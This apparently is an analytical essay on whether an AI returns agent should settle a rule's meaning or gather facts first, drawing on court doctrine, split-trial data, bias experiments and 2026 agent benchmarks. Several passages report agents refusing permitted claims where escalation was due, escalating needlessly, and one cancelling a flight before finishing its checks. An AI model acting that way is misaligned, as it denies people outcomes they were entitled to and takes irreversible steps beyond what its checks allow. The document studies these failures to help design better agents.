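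The court thus considered whether more facts would help it decide and how much harm a delay would cause. An agent can weigh the same two factors. For example, a shop about to print a label that says "unused items only" has reason to get a ruling on the phrase before the first return arrives.

The Congressional Research Service (2014) describes a broader argument for waiting from the legal scholar Alexander Bickel, who held that a court that holds back can better judge what principle should govern a controversial issue. Waiting also avoids a political conflict, though this benefit will seldom matter at a returns desk.

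### From a fixed order to discretion

The US Supreme Court also imposed a fixed order of questions and later abandoned it. The order applied to lawsuits accusing officials, such as police officers, of violating someone's constitutional rights. Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, an official does not have to pay damages unless the conduct violated a right that was clearly established at the time. A court may therefore have to decide both whether the official violated a right and whether that right was clearly established.

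In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court required judges to decide whether the alleged facts showed a constitutional violation before asking whether the law had been clear. Judges had to do this even when the official would win anyway because the law had been unclear. The Court reasoned that skipping the constitutional question in case after case could stop the law from developing.

Eight years later, in *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), the Supreme Court unanimously made the order optional. Afton Callahan had let an informant into his home. The informant bought drugs there and signalled to officers, who entered without a warrant, and Callahan later sued them. When the officers entered in 2002, every appeal court that had considered the doctrine allowing such entries had accepted it. The officers therefore had not violated clearly established law, and the Supreme Court ruled for them without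 deciding whether the entry was constitutional.

Several of the court's reasons concerned facts. When an official claims immunity at the start of a lawsuit, the judge may know little about what happened. One appeals court had complained that the answer could depend on "a kaleidoscope of facts not yet fully developed", and another had declined to follow *Saucier* because the parties had provided too few facts to define or limit a ruling. More facts don't always solve the problem, because a constitutional ruling can depend so heavily on the details of one case that it gives little guidance for others. An agent could face both problems when it asks a policy owner about a rule. The answer may be too vague to apply if the owner knows nothing about the case, or may cover only this customer if the owner knows every detail.

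The court also worried that judges were spending time on hard questions that could not affect the result, sometimes after the parties had argued them poorly. A judge who had already seen that the official would win might take less care over the constitutional question. And an official who won the case but lost on that question might be unable to appeal. This had happened in a case about the Virginia Military Institute, where a court declared a supper ceremony unconstitutional but granted the defendants immunity.

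But the justices still thought the old order was often worthwhile. It can be hard to say whether a right is clearly established without first working out what the right is. The old order is also especially valuable for questions that rarely come up in other kinds of lawsuit. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the Supreme Court repeated the concern that standards for officials could remain "permanently in limbo" if courts never reached the first question.

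The legal scholar John Jeffries argues that the harm from skipping the question depends on the right. Skipping it in a damages case does little harm if courts often define the right in other proceedings, such as criminal trials. But if people enforce the right mainly through damages cases, they may be left with only its narrowest accepted meaning.

*Pearson* leaves the choice to the judge "in light of the circumstances" and offers no formula. An agent could decide based on how many similar cases it expects, since a ruling that also covers later returns can soon save more work than it took. An agent that closes each case in the easiest way may never notice that it keeps avoiding the same question.

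### Evidence from split trials

Some of the best data on ordering come from trials that separate liability from damages. In a personal injury case, the jury must decide whether the defendant is legally responsible and, if so, how much to award. These questions raise the same practical issue as questions of meaning and fact, because an answer to the first may make the second unnecessary. The two pairs do not correspond, however, since liability and damages each involve a good deal of evidence.

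In 1959 the federal trial court in Chicago adopted a rule that encouraged judges to split trials and try liability first. Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan published a study of the rule's effects in 1963, and Zeisel (1968) explained the study's method in *The Indirect Experiment*. A direct experiment would have required choosing at random which cases to split, and nobody proposed this to the court. But the court already assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges split trials much more often than others, so the researchers could compare the average length of trials under different judges.

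Judges who split more trials had shorter ones on average. The researchers estimated that splitting shortened the average trial by about 20%, from 3.8 days to 3.0. In a third of all cases, the jury found no liability, so nobody had to try damages. When the jury found liability, the parties usually settled the damages quickly.

Random assignment made the cases comparable but did not control for differences between judges. A judge who liked to split trials might also have been stricter with slow lawyers. Zeisel called the conclusion tentative, and the data came from a single court.

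A rough calculation suggests that settlements accounted for a good part of the saving. In an example from Gensler's *Bifurcation Unbound* (2000), evidence about damages takes up a third of a trial. If half of all trials end with a verdict for the defendant and another 20% settle after a verdict on liability, splitting the trial saves about 23% of trial time (0.7 × 0.33). In the Chicago study, only a third of trials ended because the jury found no liability. If damages also took up a third of the time there, those verdicts alone would have saved about 11%. An agent would get the rest of the saving only if customers changed or dropped their requests after hearing its first answer.

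Despite these results, splitting never became routine in federal courts. According to Gensler, critics feared that it would change verdicts, mainly by stopping juries from softening harsh legal rules with compromise awards. In a 1966 official note to the federal rules, the rulemakers warned judges not to order separate trials routinely, and most judges have since treated splitting as a specialised tool. Gensler thinks the presumption against it is unjustified.

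A question other than liability is sometimes the most useful one to try first. Gensler notes that judges in asbestos cases often try damages first because the parties disagree about them most. In litigation over the drug Bendectin, a jury first considered whether the drug caused birth defects. It found that the drug did not, so 844 cases no longer needed individual trials on causation and damages. This was a question of fact, but answering it once resolved many cases, as an agent might hope a ruling on an unclear rule would.

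*Sequential Versus Unitary Trials* (Landes, 1993) concludes that separate trials lower the expected cost of a dispute for both sides. But lower costs give plaintiffs more reason to sue, and separate trials also make an out-of-court settlement less likely, so the overall cost of litigation could rise. *Sequential versus Unitary Trials with Asymmetric Information* (Chen, Chien and Chu, 1997) examines how the first stage can reveal private information before the plaintiff decides whether to continue.

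These are theoretical results about people who plan around the procedure. They may apply only weakly to a shop, where a customer is unlikely to know what the agent checks first. They would matter more if each quick, easy decision encouraged more people to try returning used headphones.

### How an agent's position differs from a court's

The most important difference is authority. A judge who decides a motion to dismiss or interprets a patent can settle the legal question without outside help, at least until an appeal, and so can start with meaning. An agent that lacks authority over its policy is more like a national court with a question about EU law. The recommended procedure for those courts is to establish the factual background before referring the question.

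That recommendation partly reflects how slow references are. The Court of Justice usually takes more than a year to answer, so a premature question can waste a lot of time. If a policy owner replies within minutes, an agent can ask early and follow up if the answer is incomplete. The agent still needs to provide context, however quick the reply. A faster appeal would not have made "rigid" any clearer to the judges in *Wilson*.

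Gathering facts also takes less time and money for many agents than for courts. In litigation, each side may have to search its files, question witnesses and pay lawyers, and these burdens are a strong reason to test the law first. An agent may be able to open an order record in a second. Its position is then closer to *Tilling*, where a little evidence could have made a long argument about meaning unnecessary. The comparison is weaker for facts that only a customer can supply, since each question takes the customer's time.

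Courts can also rely on opposing parties to catch mistakes. If a judge proposes to decide a point on assumed facts, the side those facts would harm can object. A customer talking to a returns agent may not know what the agent has assumed, and nobody else in the conversation has a reason to check. An agent that gets a ruling on assumed facts therefore has to verify them itself before acting on it.

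## How the order can bias the answers

The cost calculations treated the answers as fixed, but the order of asking may affect them. A policy owner might choose a different reading if the agent asks after gathering the facts instead of before, and a customer might describe the headphones differently depending on what the agent has already said.

Suppose the agent gathers the facts first and finds that the headphones show no wear but their log records an evening's use. It forwards the customer's whole message to the policy owner. The message explains that she bought the headphones for her father, who tried them once in hospital and died that week. The policy owner now knows that she gets a refund under reading A (no wear) but not under reading B (never switched on). He may choose A out of sympathy and sincerely believe he chose it because it fits the word "unused".

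Now suppose the agent gets the ruling first, and it is B. The agent tells another customer that only pairs that have never been switched on qualify, then asks whether he has switched his on. He did, for a minute, but he now knows that saying so will lose him the refund.

Under facts first, sympathy would tend to push rulings toward reading A, because with the earlier figures, four out of five escalations concern an unworn but activated pair, where A helps the customer. If a ruling covers later cases, sympathy affects those too. Suppose sympathy changes one ruling in five, and each ruling governs 50 later returns, half of which depend on the reading. On average, five later returns per ruling (0.2 × 50 × 0.5) would be decided differently because of sympathy for a different customer.

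### Coherence-based reasoning

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) studied how a verdict and the arguments for it influence each other. They invented a lawsuit in which a software company, Quest, goes bankrupt shortly after an investor, Jack Smith, posts a negative message about it on an electronic bulletin board. Quest sues him for libel.

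The two sides disagree about the facts: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, and what Smith's motive was. They also disagree about law or policy: whether Smith broke a company regulation that required him to notify management first, whether the law should regulate speech on the internet, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

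University students rated each point separately before they heard about the case, using short descriptions of other people and companies. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. The researchers put the ratings on a scale from −5 to 5, where higher scores favour Quest. In the first ratings, students who later decided for Quest averaged 0.37 and those who decided for Smith averaged −0.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second ratings, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, and all six points had moved towards the verdict.

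The students' views on the six points also became more consistent with one another and with their verdicts. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, only two were significantly positive at first, but 20 were afterwards. The 48 students split 26 to 22 on the verdict, yet three quarters of them rated their confidence at one of the top two levels.

Half of these students also rated the points after reading the case but before giving a verdict, while they waited for a ruling they believed another judge was about to make. Their ratings had already shifted, so the shift was not just an attempt to defend a verdict. However, they had already said which way they were leaning.

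In a later experiment, the researchers varied one fact. Half of the 64 students read that Smith had a history of constructively criticising companies he invested in, and the other half read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. Smith's history is relevant to his motive, but it also changed students' views on whether his message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse and whether he broke the regulation.

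The regulation result is the closest to the headphones case, because students applied a written rule to the same conduct. It comes from only 36 students, since a clerical error left the question out of some booklets. Views on regulating the internet and on the newspaper comparison moved in the same direction, but neither change was significant by itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a person's character affects judgments of fact and the application of a rule than that it affects views on general questions of law.

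Simon has since developed these findings into a theory of coherence-based reasoning. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) argues that premises and facts lead to a conclusion, but that the emerging conclusion also changes how people see them. The chosen decision ends up looking better supported than it was. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports that when participants changed their preferred decision, their evaluation of the facts changed to match.

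In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) stress that this process is usually helpful, because people often have to reach one decision from many conflicting cues. It produces bias when something that shouldn't count has too much influence. They also describe a norm that reasoning should run from premises to conclusions, not the reverse. Engisch's lawyer, who looks back and forth between the rule and the facts, can follow this norm while using the facts to discover possible readings, but breaks it by choosing a reading because it gives a preferred result.

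### Sympathetic and unsympathetic parties

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, asked judges a narrow question of meaning. In the Ohio version, the judges had to decide whether a man who pasted a forged US visa into his genuine Peruvian passport was "forging an identification card". According to Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, half the judges read that the man had come to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and half that a drug cartel had hired him to track down a thief. The judges were more willing to interpret the law in favour of the father. Katz points out that the man's purpose might matter to his sentence, but not to whether he had committed forgery.

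Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, varied both a precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect on the judges. The rate at which they upheld the decision under appeal, however, differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

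Other experiments complicate these results. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 law students. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, and the students' did the opposite. It is therefore risky to assume that a shop manager would react like either group.

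Katz also tested whether instructions on interpreting a rule could reduce the bias. In one of his four cases, a law gives passengers $400 if the "commencement of flight" is at least eight hours late, and expressly makes fault and damage irrelevant. A plane leaves the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and takes off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. Some participants read about a passenger who rarely complains and suffered badly because of the crew's negligence. Others read about a habitual complainer whom bad weather had barely inconvenienced.

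Katz told some of the 262 laypeople in this study to focus on the plain meaning of the text, some on what the legislature would have intended, and some on the most reasonable policy. Across the four cases, support for the person was 21.7 percentage points higher in the sympathetic version among those considering intention and 26.4 points higher among those considering policy, but 1.5 points lower among those considering the plain meaning. In a second study, 339 legal practitioners showed the bias in only two of the four cases, and the plain-meaning instruction again reduced it.

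A shop could give its policy owner the same instruction, but Katz gave participants no evidence about intention or policy, so those who considered these had to guess. A policy owner who remembers why the shop wrote the rule has to guess less. The study also measured bias, not whether the plain-meaning answers were better. Fuller's memorial truck shows how a reader who ignores a rule's purpose can go wrong.

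None of these experiments tests the effect of order directly, by having some people settle the law first and others the facts. They mostly vary who benefits, not when the decision-maker finds out. A policy owner who knows nothing about the customer can't favour her, so ruling before learning the facts should remove this kind of bias, but the experiments don't show how large the improvement would be.

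### Reports that fit the rule

The second effect, in which customers adjust what they report, depends on incentives. Suppose the ruling is B, the log is unreadable and the agent has only the customer's word. Of 100 customers, 50 have never switched their headphones on, and all 50 say so. If the agent asks an open question before explaining the rule, perhaps 45 of the other 50 mention switching theirs on and 5 deny it. A claim that the headphones were never switched on is then true 91% of the time (50 out of 55). If the agent explains the rule first and only 20 of the other 50 admit switching theirs on, the same claim is true 62.5% of the time (50 out of 80).

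These figures are invented, but they show why the same answer can be weaker evidence after the agent has disclosed the test. What the agent tells the customer doesn't affect the activation log, which is another reason to prefer lookup to clarification when a record can supply the fact. A photo is also harder to adjust than a description, although the customer can still photograph the better side.

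Customers may also adjust their answers without meaning to deceive. Someone who wants a refund may come to feel that a minute's test doesn't count as switching the headphones on. In a small follow-up, Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before reading about the lawsuit. Those who had since decided for Smith remembered their ratings as averaging −1.32, when the actual average was −0.30. But the students were recalling opinions rather than events, and the difference between the two sides' memories was not quite statistically significant.

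### Testing an AI agent for the same effects

An AI agent that reads the policy and the customer's story together might also let the story influence how it interprets the policy. Experiments on people can't establish whether it does.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related risk that they call "interpretive lock-in". When later steps reuse a model's first interpretation, that interpretation can become the default and keep the model from considering others. For example, an agent might write "item is unused" in its notes after seeing the photo, then not reconsider this when the log arrives. They don't measure how often this happens.

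Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, built a system that settles what a vague term means before applying it to the facts. A model uses past Chinese court cases to write an explanation of when a term applies, such as "dwelling" in the law on theft. A model then uses this explanation to decide whether the term covers a new case. The explanations helped models apply the terms, but the researchers did not test whether this order made the models less likely to favour one party.

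A shop can test its own agent by giving it the same unworn, activated pair many times, changing only the customer's story, and counting how often it chooses A. It can then keep the story fixed and change whether the agent commits to a reading before or after it sees the facts. DRIP-R found that agents can be inconsistent even when nothing changes, so the shop needs many runs. With 100 runs of each version, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

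### Safeguards

What each person knows when they answer matters more than whether the agent asks about the rule's meaning or the facts first. Even if the agent knows the whole case, the policy owner can rule without hearing the customer's story, and the customer can describe the headphones without hearing the ruling.

The agent can ask the policy owner about "a pair with no visible wear and one recorded activation" without mentioning the customer, but the owner can still see that A would lead to a refund. To hide who would benefit, the agent can ask about all four combinations of wear and activation without saying which is the real case. This takes the owner longer, so it is most worthwhile when the ruling will also apply to later returns.

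Asking about all four combinations also gives the owner some context, which the appeal judges in *Wilson* lacked when they had to interpret a patent without knowing about the accused bats. But the agent may leave out a detail that matters under a reading it hasn't considered. If it doesn't mention that the customer used the headphones for only two minutes, the owner has no reason to suggest a reading that allows a brief trial.

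The shop can still consider hardship when it decides whether to make an exception. If the agent asks what "unused" means before mentioning the customer's father, the owner can refund the customer without changing the word's meaning for everyone else.

An agent that has permission to interpret the policy can write down its reading before it opens the log, in a separate step where it can see the policy but not the customer's messages. But writing the reading down may not be enough. The students in Holyoak and Simon's study recorded their first ratings only minutes before reading about the lawsuit, and still moved away from them. Nobody had asked them to keep to those ratings, so an agent that must follow its written reading might be less likely to move away from it.

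Reasons written after the decision are a weaker check, because the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study left out the characteristics that seem to have influenced them. But Katz cites research in which writing down a decision, taking time before deciding or signing a declaration of impartiality reduced bias.

A reading fixed in advance can also turn out badly. Suppose the agent has written that any activation on the log makes a pair used, and then finds that the only activation was a test at the factory. It should be able to revise the reading, but only for a reason that would apply equally to a customer it found less sympathetic, such as that a factory test is not use.

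Before explaining the test, the agent can ask the customer open questions, such as what condition the headphones are in and what the customer has done with them since they arrived. A leading question such as "You haven't switched them on, have you?" would reveal the test.

But customers can fairly expect to know the rule that will decide their case. Explaining it can also bring out facts the agent wouldn't have asked about, such as that a shop assistant switched the headphones on to demonstrate them. Delaying the explanation by one question is much easier to justify than withholding it. If the customer asks what the rule is, the agent should say what it knows and, if there is no ruling yet, that the meaning is unsettled. It should also explain the rule before refusing a refund and let the customer correct or add to the earlier answer. The agent should check a changed answer against the log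 where possible, but the change doesn't prove that the customer is lying, because people often remember a detail only once they learn it matters.

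## Agents that follow a fixed order of remedies

A shop can set the order of remedies in advance and have its agent follow that order in every case. Researchers have proposed several such orders. Most of their tests involve missing facts and a rule whose meaning is settled, so the results apply only partly to cases where the rule is also unclear.

### A checklist for unemployment claims

In the United States, state agencies decide who is eligible for unemployment benefits. Eligibility often depends on why a job ended, which the worker and the employer may describe incompletely or differently. Deciding too soon can do great harm. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Learning When Not to Decide* that Michigan's automated system falsely accused over 20,000 residents of fraud in 2015. Their method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes a language model list what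 information is missing before it may decide.

SPEC extracts the facts F from a description of the case, and derives the requirements R from statutes, case law and the agency's guidance. It then works out the gap G:

G = {r in R : the facts F do not adequately support r}

If G is empty, SPEC decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and names the missing information. Taken literally, the formula would also put a requirement in G when the facts show the claimant fails it, although the agency could then refuse the claim. SPEC evidently doesn't work that way, since it decided 90% of the ineligible cases correctly.

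Three model agents work in sequence. The first writes the checklist and may not assess anything. The second compares each item with the facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. The third reviews both steps, can overturn them, and considers whether each remaining gap could change the outcome. All three accept a stated fact unless another stated fact contradicts it, and they infer nothing from what is left unstated.

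To test SPEC, the researchers worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them the materials it uses to train human adjudicators. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado law and, in 56% of them, withheld one to four facts needed to reach a decision. They gave the questions to four standard systems (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM), each of which could retrieve the relevant law and guidance.

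With complete facts, these systems were right 84–90% of the time. When facts were missing, they recognised this in only 15% of cases on average, from 8% for Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM to 30% for GPT 5.2. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, though none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

Stricter instructions produced the opposite mistake. When the prompt told GPT 5.2 to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, it did so in 90% of the inconclusive cases, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. The researchers also added SPEC's gap-finding instructions to five advanced prompting methods. With these combinations, 84–96% of the inconclusive cases were recognised, but only 50–74% of the complete ones were decided correctly.

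SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5, scored 89% on both kinds of case. Much of the gain seems to come from separating the steps, because a single agent that did all three jobs in one pass scored 78% overall. The overall figures need some care, though, because an agent that always answered "inconclusive" would score 56%, slightly more than any of the four standard systems.

### A checklist already contains a reading

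One of the paper's examples shows where the meaning of a rule enters this procedure. An employer permanently cut a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, citing its budget, and the worker quit within a week. The usual local rate for the job was $32 to $38. To qualify for benefits, the worker must have objected to the cut and not accepted it, and the cut must have been "unreasonable". Under the guidance, adjudicators should consider the state of the economy, the employer's finances, whether the cut applied to one person or to everyone in the same job class, and whether similar workers accepted it.

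The description doesn't mention other workers, and whether that matters depends on what "unreasonable" means. On one reading, a cut is unreasonable if it takes pay well below the local rate. The adjudicator can already apply that reading, because $25 is 22% below the bottom of the range. On another reading, even a deep cut is reasonable if a struggling employer imposes it on everyone, so the adjudicator has to find out who else took the cut and how the firm was doing.

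Complete facts might not settle the case either. Suppose the firm was close to bankruptcy and cut everybody's pay to $25. The passage the paper quotes from the guidance lists factors but not how to weigh them, so two careful adjudicators could still disagree.

R therefore depends on a reading of the rule. SPEC's first agent helps choose that reading when it decides what belongs on the checklist, and the other two also help when they decide which considerations are relevant and what would satisfy each requirement. Afane and colleagues describe ambiguity in a rule's meaning as complementary to the lack of facts they studied, and acknowledge that they did not test facts "whose legal relevance is itself contested". The 89% figure measures how well SPEC finds missing facts when the requirements are taken as given.

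If a SPEC-style agent in the headphones case puts only "no visible wear" on its checklist, a photo of a spotless pair leaves G empty, and the agent gives a refund under reading A without opening the log.

A cautious agent might put both "no visible wear" and "never switched on" on the list. This looks safer, but it creates a third reading, under which headphones must pass both tests, and it refuses every pair on which A and B disagree. The earlier figures (a 0.6 probability of A, wear on 20% of pairs and an activation on 50%) show the effect:

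| Checklist | What the agent gathers | Pairs refunded | Chance of a wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wear (A) | Photo | 80% | 20% |
| Never switched on (B) | Log | 50% | 30% |
| Both on one list | Photo and log | 40% | 28% |
| A separate list for each reading | Photo and log, plus a ruling if the lists disagree | 68% | 0% |

The combined list makes more errors than the first list, even though the agent has gathered an extra fact. Keeping a separate checklist for each reading is a better repair, and amounts to facts first with an outcome check. This repair would fit SPEC's structure, but Afane and colleagues did not test it. It also can't help with a reading that the agent never listed.

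### A fixed priority among seven actions

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, set a broader problem. Given a written policy, some tools, notes on the session and a customer's request, an agent has to choose its next action. A hidden program, which they call an executor, works out the correct choice. It checks seven rules in a fixed order and stops at the first that holds:

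1. Refuse if the policy prohibits the request and no human approval could permit it.
2. Escalate if only an authorised person could permit the request, or if the policy requires human review.
3. Ask for clarification if a required value is missing and only the customer can supply it.
4. Ask for confirmation if an action with side effects needs the customer's consent and the customer hasn't yet given it.
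5. Call several tools if the request needs two or more calls.
6. Call one tool if one call is enough.
7. Answer if the text alone is sufficient.

In one item, a customer asks how a life insurance claim is progressing. The session notes don't include the claim's status, so the agent should call a tool. In a nearly identical item, the notes show that a document review is in progress, so the agent should answer without calling a tool. The executor also produces a proof that lists the rule it applied and the factors that triggered it.

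The researchers first asked two commercial models to label items based on real statutes and company policies. The models agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.47 on one set and 0.40 on another. The researchers then computed the answers from hidden factors, so no one had to judge them.

A Korean business AI model with 27 billion parameters chose the correct action in 70.7% of the final benchmark's 300 items when it answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, it reached 85.3% when it wrote its decision as a structured object and 88.0% when it gave a single-letter code. Reasoning made a larger difference on 30 pairs of twin items like the insurance example. The model got both items right in 37–47% of the pairs without reasoning and in 77–80% with it.

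We can learn little from these scores about how agents handle contested meaning, because the researchers filtered it out. A second model looked for another reading of each item that would make a different action correct, and the researchers rejected the item if it found one. This makes the answer key much easier to defend, but it removes the cases in which an agent faces both an unclear rule and missing facts. DRIP-R, by contrast, used unclear clauses on purpose. The published example also has no factor for a clause with two readings.

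#### Refusing when the agent should escalate

The benchmark reveals a weakness that could matter a lot in the combined case. The researchers gave one version of the model extra training on three distinctions between actions, but not on when to refuse and when to escalate. When tested without reasoning, this version refused 99% of the requests it should have refused, but escalated only 41% of those it should have escalated.

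About 29% of its refusals were wrong. The published rates imply roughly 20 wrong refusals and 23 missed escalations, so many of the missed escalations probably ended as refusals.

If a pair of headphones is spotless but its log shows an evening's use, the agent should escalate the case. If it refuses the refund instead, it has adopted reading B without a ruling, and the customer loses a refund that the policy owner might have allowed.

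#### The headphones under this order

The benchmark tests one choice at a time. To handle a whole return, an agent could go through the seven rules again after each step. But none of the rules covers a contested meaning, so the agent would decide the return based on a reading of "unused" it hadn't examined. If it took the word to mean "without wear", it would reach the third rule, ask for a photo, and refund a spotless pair. If it took the word to mean "never switched on", it would reach the sixth rule and open the log.

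Suppose the shop fixes this by adding contested meaning to the escalation rule. The agent will ask the policy owner what "unused" means before it opens the log or looks up the purchase date, even if the customer bought the headphones 90 days ago and both readings lead to a refusal. On the earlier figures, the readings also agree for half of the pairs within the 30-day limit, so half of those escalations would be unnecessary too. As the cost calculations showed, escalating this early is wasteful when a ruling is expensive and covers only one case.

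Asking for clarification before calling tools can also waste the customer's time. If the agent treats the photo as required, it asks for one before looking up the purchase date, even though the date may make the photo unnecessary. The benchmark avoids this problem because its designers decide in advance which facts are required. A working agent has to find this out itself, often through a quick lookup.

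The shop could reduce both problems by putting quick lookups first and escalating a disputed meaning only when resolving it could still change the outcome.

### Contracts that separate abstaining, escalating and clarifying

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes that companies write a "behavior contract" for each important decision an agent makes. The contract specifies what the agent must do, what it must not do, what evidence it needs and when it should stop. It gives separate triggers for three ways of leaving a request unresolved:

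- The agent abstains when required evidence is missing, stale or contradictory. It withholds its conclusion and explains why.
- It escalates when an accountable person should make the decision.
- It clarifies when the customer's request is ambiguous, for example if someone who bought two pairs of headphones asks to return "the headphones".

Song argues that grouping problems with the evidence, the risk and the customer's intent into one category hides which of them occurred. The contract doesn't rank all three, but it does put evidence before decisions. If any required item is unresolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name the item.

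An unclear rule doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the evidence may be complete and the request clear. The sample contract's escalation trigger covers personal data and actions with far-reaching effects, but not a clause with two readings, so a shop would have to add a trigger for that itself.

The contract is more useful for distinguishing a missing fact from a negative one. In Song's example, a program must allocate 600 kilowatts of demand across two data centres. One can supply 400 kilowatts, and the record for the other is missing. A program that uses a common shortcut treats the missing record as zero and reports a 200-kilowatt shortage. A program that follows the contract reports that it has insufficient evidence.

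The activation log raises the same issue. If a complete log shows no activation, the agent can treat the headphones as never switched on. If the log fails to load, the agent has no information about their use. An agent that treats a failed load as no activation will issue refunds during a server outage for headphones that may have been used.

Song also deals with ambiguity before the agent starts work. The business owner approves the contract, and domain experts help write scenarios, including borderline cases, that state the expected outcome. Experts also label real cases independently, and if they keep disagreeing, the rule usually goes back for review.

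A shop could include a spotless pair whose log shows an evening's use among the scenarios. If the policy owner fills in the expected outcome, that answer is a ruling. The owner makes it before any particular customer can win their sympathy, and it takes little effort compared with interrupting the owner later.

This only works for questions that somebody foresees. As with Hart's toy car, the people writing the contract may not notice the problem until a case arises. If the contract requires a photo but not the log, a photo of a spotless pair meets every evidence requirement, and the agent gives a refund based on reading A. If the contract requires both, the agent gathers both for every return, and one of them becomes useless once the policy owner chooses between A and B. A later review using Song's method can classify the unclear wording as a defect in the contract and send it for revision,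 but only after the customer has received an answer.

A company using contracts also has to stop its agents from escalating too often. Song counts an "avoidable abstention" whenever an agent refuses or escalates despite having the evidence and authority to act, and limits how often this may happen. An agent therefore can't meet its safety targets by sending everything to a person.

There is little evidence yet on how well the whole method works. Song's first case study is the data-centre program, which contains no language model. The second is an invented example about product reviews, with numbers chosen to illustrate the method. Song calls for a controlled study with a named model.

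### What a fixed order is good for

A fixed order can go wrong in all these ways, but it makes mistakes easier to trace. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, tested this with an agent that scheduled meetings. A request needed a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees. In one design, a model first judged whether it had all four in usable form, and a fixed rule then determined whether it scheduled the meeting or asked a question.

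This design succeeded in every scenario with a small IBM model. When the same model instead chose between asking and scheduling within a single prompt, its success rate fell to 10% for requests that lacked all four details.

With a Llama model, the fixed rule succeeded only 75% of the time when one detail was missing. Sun could find the reason because the steps were separate. In the main failures, the model correctly identified the duration as the only missing detail, and the rule correctly selected asking the user as the next step. But the step that wrote the question produced one about something the user had already supplied, such as the start time. Restricting the question to the missing detail raised success to 100% without any change to the other steps.

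The experiment was small, with ten runs per scenario, and covered only missing facts. But a record of separate steps could also reveal an interpretation of the rule that nobody had checked. A policy owner who reads a SPEC-style checklist can see the line where "unused" became "no visible wear" and correct it for every later return.

A fixed order can also make an agent more consistent, which is valuable given how often DRIP-R's agents changed their answers. Ordinary code that applies the order will choose the same action whenever it receives the same inputs. Those inputs may still vary, because a model supplies them.

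Han and colleagues measured some of this variation by restarting their model and repeating the test on policies like those in its training. When the model reasoned and wrote out a structured decision, an average of 3% of its choices changed between restarts. When it gave a single code without reasoning, only 0.3% changed, and they detected no loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar policies, leaving out the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 15 to 17 percentage points. A shop with a new policy may therefore have to accept some inconsistency to get better decisions.

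Consistency also doesn't prove that a reading is right. An agent that always assumes A treats its customers alike, but if the policy owner meant B, it makes the same mistake with every used but spotless pair.

Companies can test an agent for consistency before they release it. For rules about safety and abstention, Song counts a test case as passed only if the agent succeeds in every one of three to five runs. If an agent is right 95% of the time and its runs are independent, it will pass a five-run test only 77% of the time.

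A written order is also easier to teach. Colorado already trains its human adjudicators with the guides behind SPEC's checklists, and Han and colleagues found that a model can learn particular boundaries from examples. Compared with training on the same amount of randomly chosen material, training on contrasting cases that differed in one relevant factor raised accuracy by 17.5 points on the choice between answering and calling a tool, and by 20 points on the choice between calling a tool and asking for confirmation. The contrasting cases also contained more tool calls, which may explain part of the gain.

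The researchers detected no improvement in the choice between refusing and escalating, which the new examples did not cover. A shop that wants its agent to escalate contested meanings should probably teach it with examples of doing so.

The order matters most when an action can't be undone. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and hold back on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a conflict in the instructions or a failed tool. The best model handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of the pairs.

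Some agents stopped only after they had acted. One cancelled a flight, then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and left the traveller with no flight. Each pair contained only one trigger, so Liu and colleagues did not test an unclear rule combined with missing facts. But a rule that requires an agent to finish its checks before any irreversible step should help in both situations. At the returns desk, it would stop the agent from sending the money before opening the log.

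A fixed order can include branches that depend on what the agent finds. For example, a shop could tell its agent to check the purchase date first and then follow the branching plan from the cost calculations. Those instructions fit on one page, and a new employee could follow them. But the plan has the lowest cost only while the figures in those calculations hold. If the policy owner changes from a committee that meets monthly to someone at the next desk, the shop has to rewrite the instructions.

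## Agents that choose the next remedy as they go

An agent can recalculate its next step after each answer, using current costs and probabilities, rather than follow instructions that may be out of date. If the policy owner goes on leave, the agent can gather more facts before asking for a ruling, without anyone rewriting its instructions. Most designs of this kind assume the agent lacks one piece of information and can ask one person for it, so they cover only part of the problem when the rule is also unclear.

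### When to stop searching and ask

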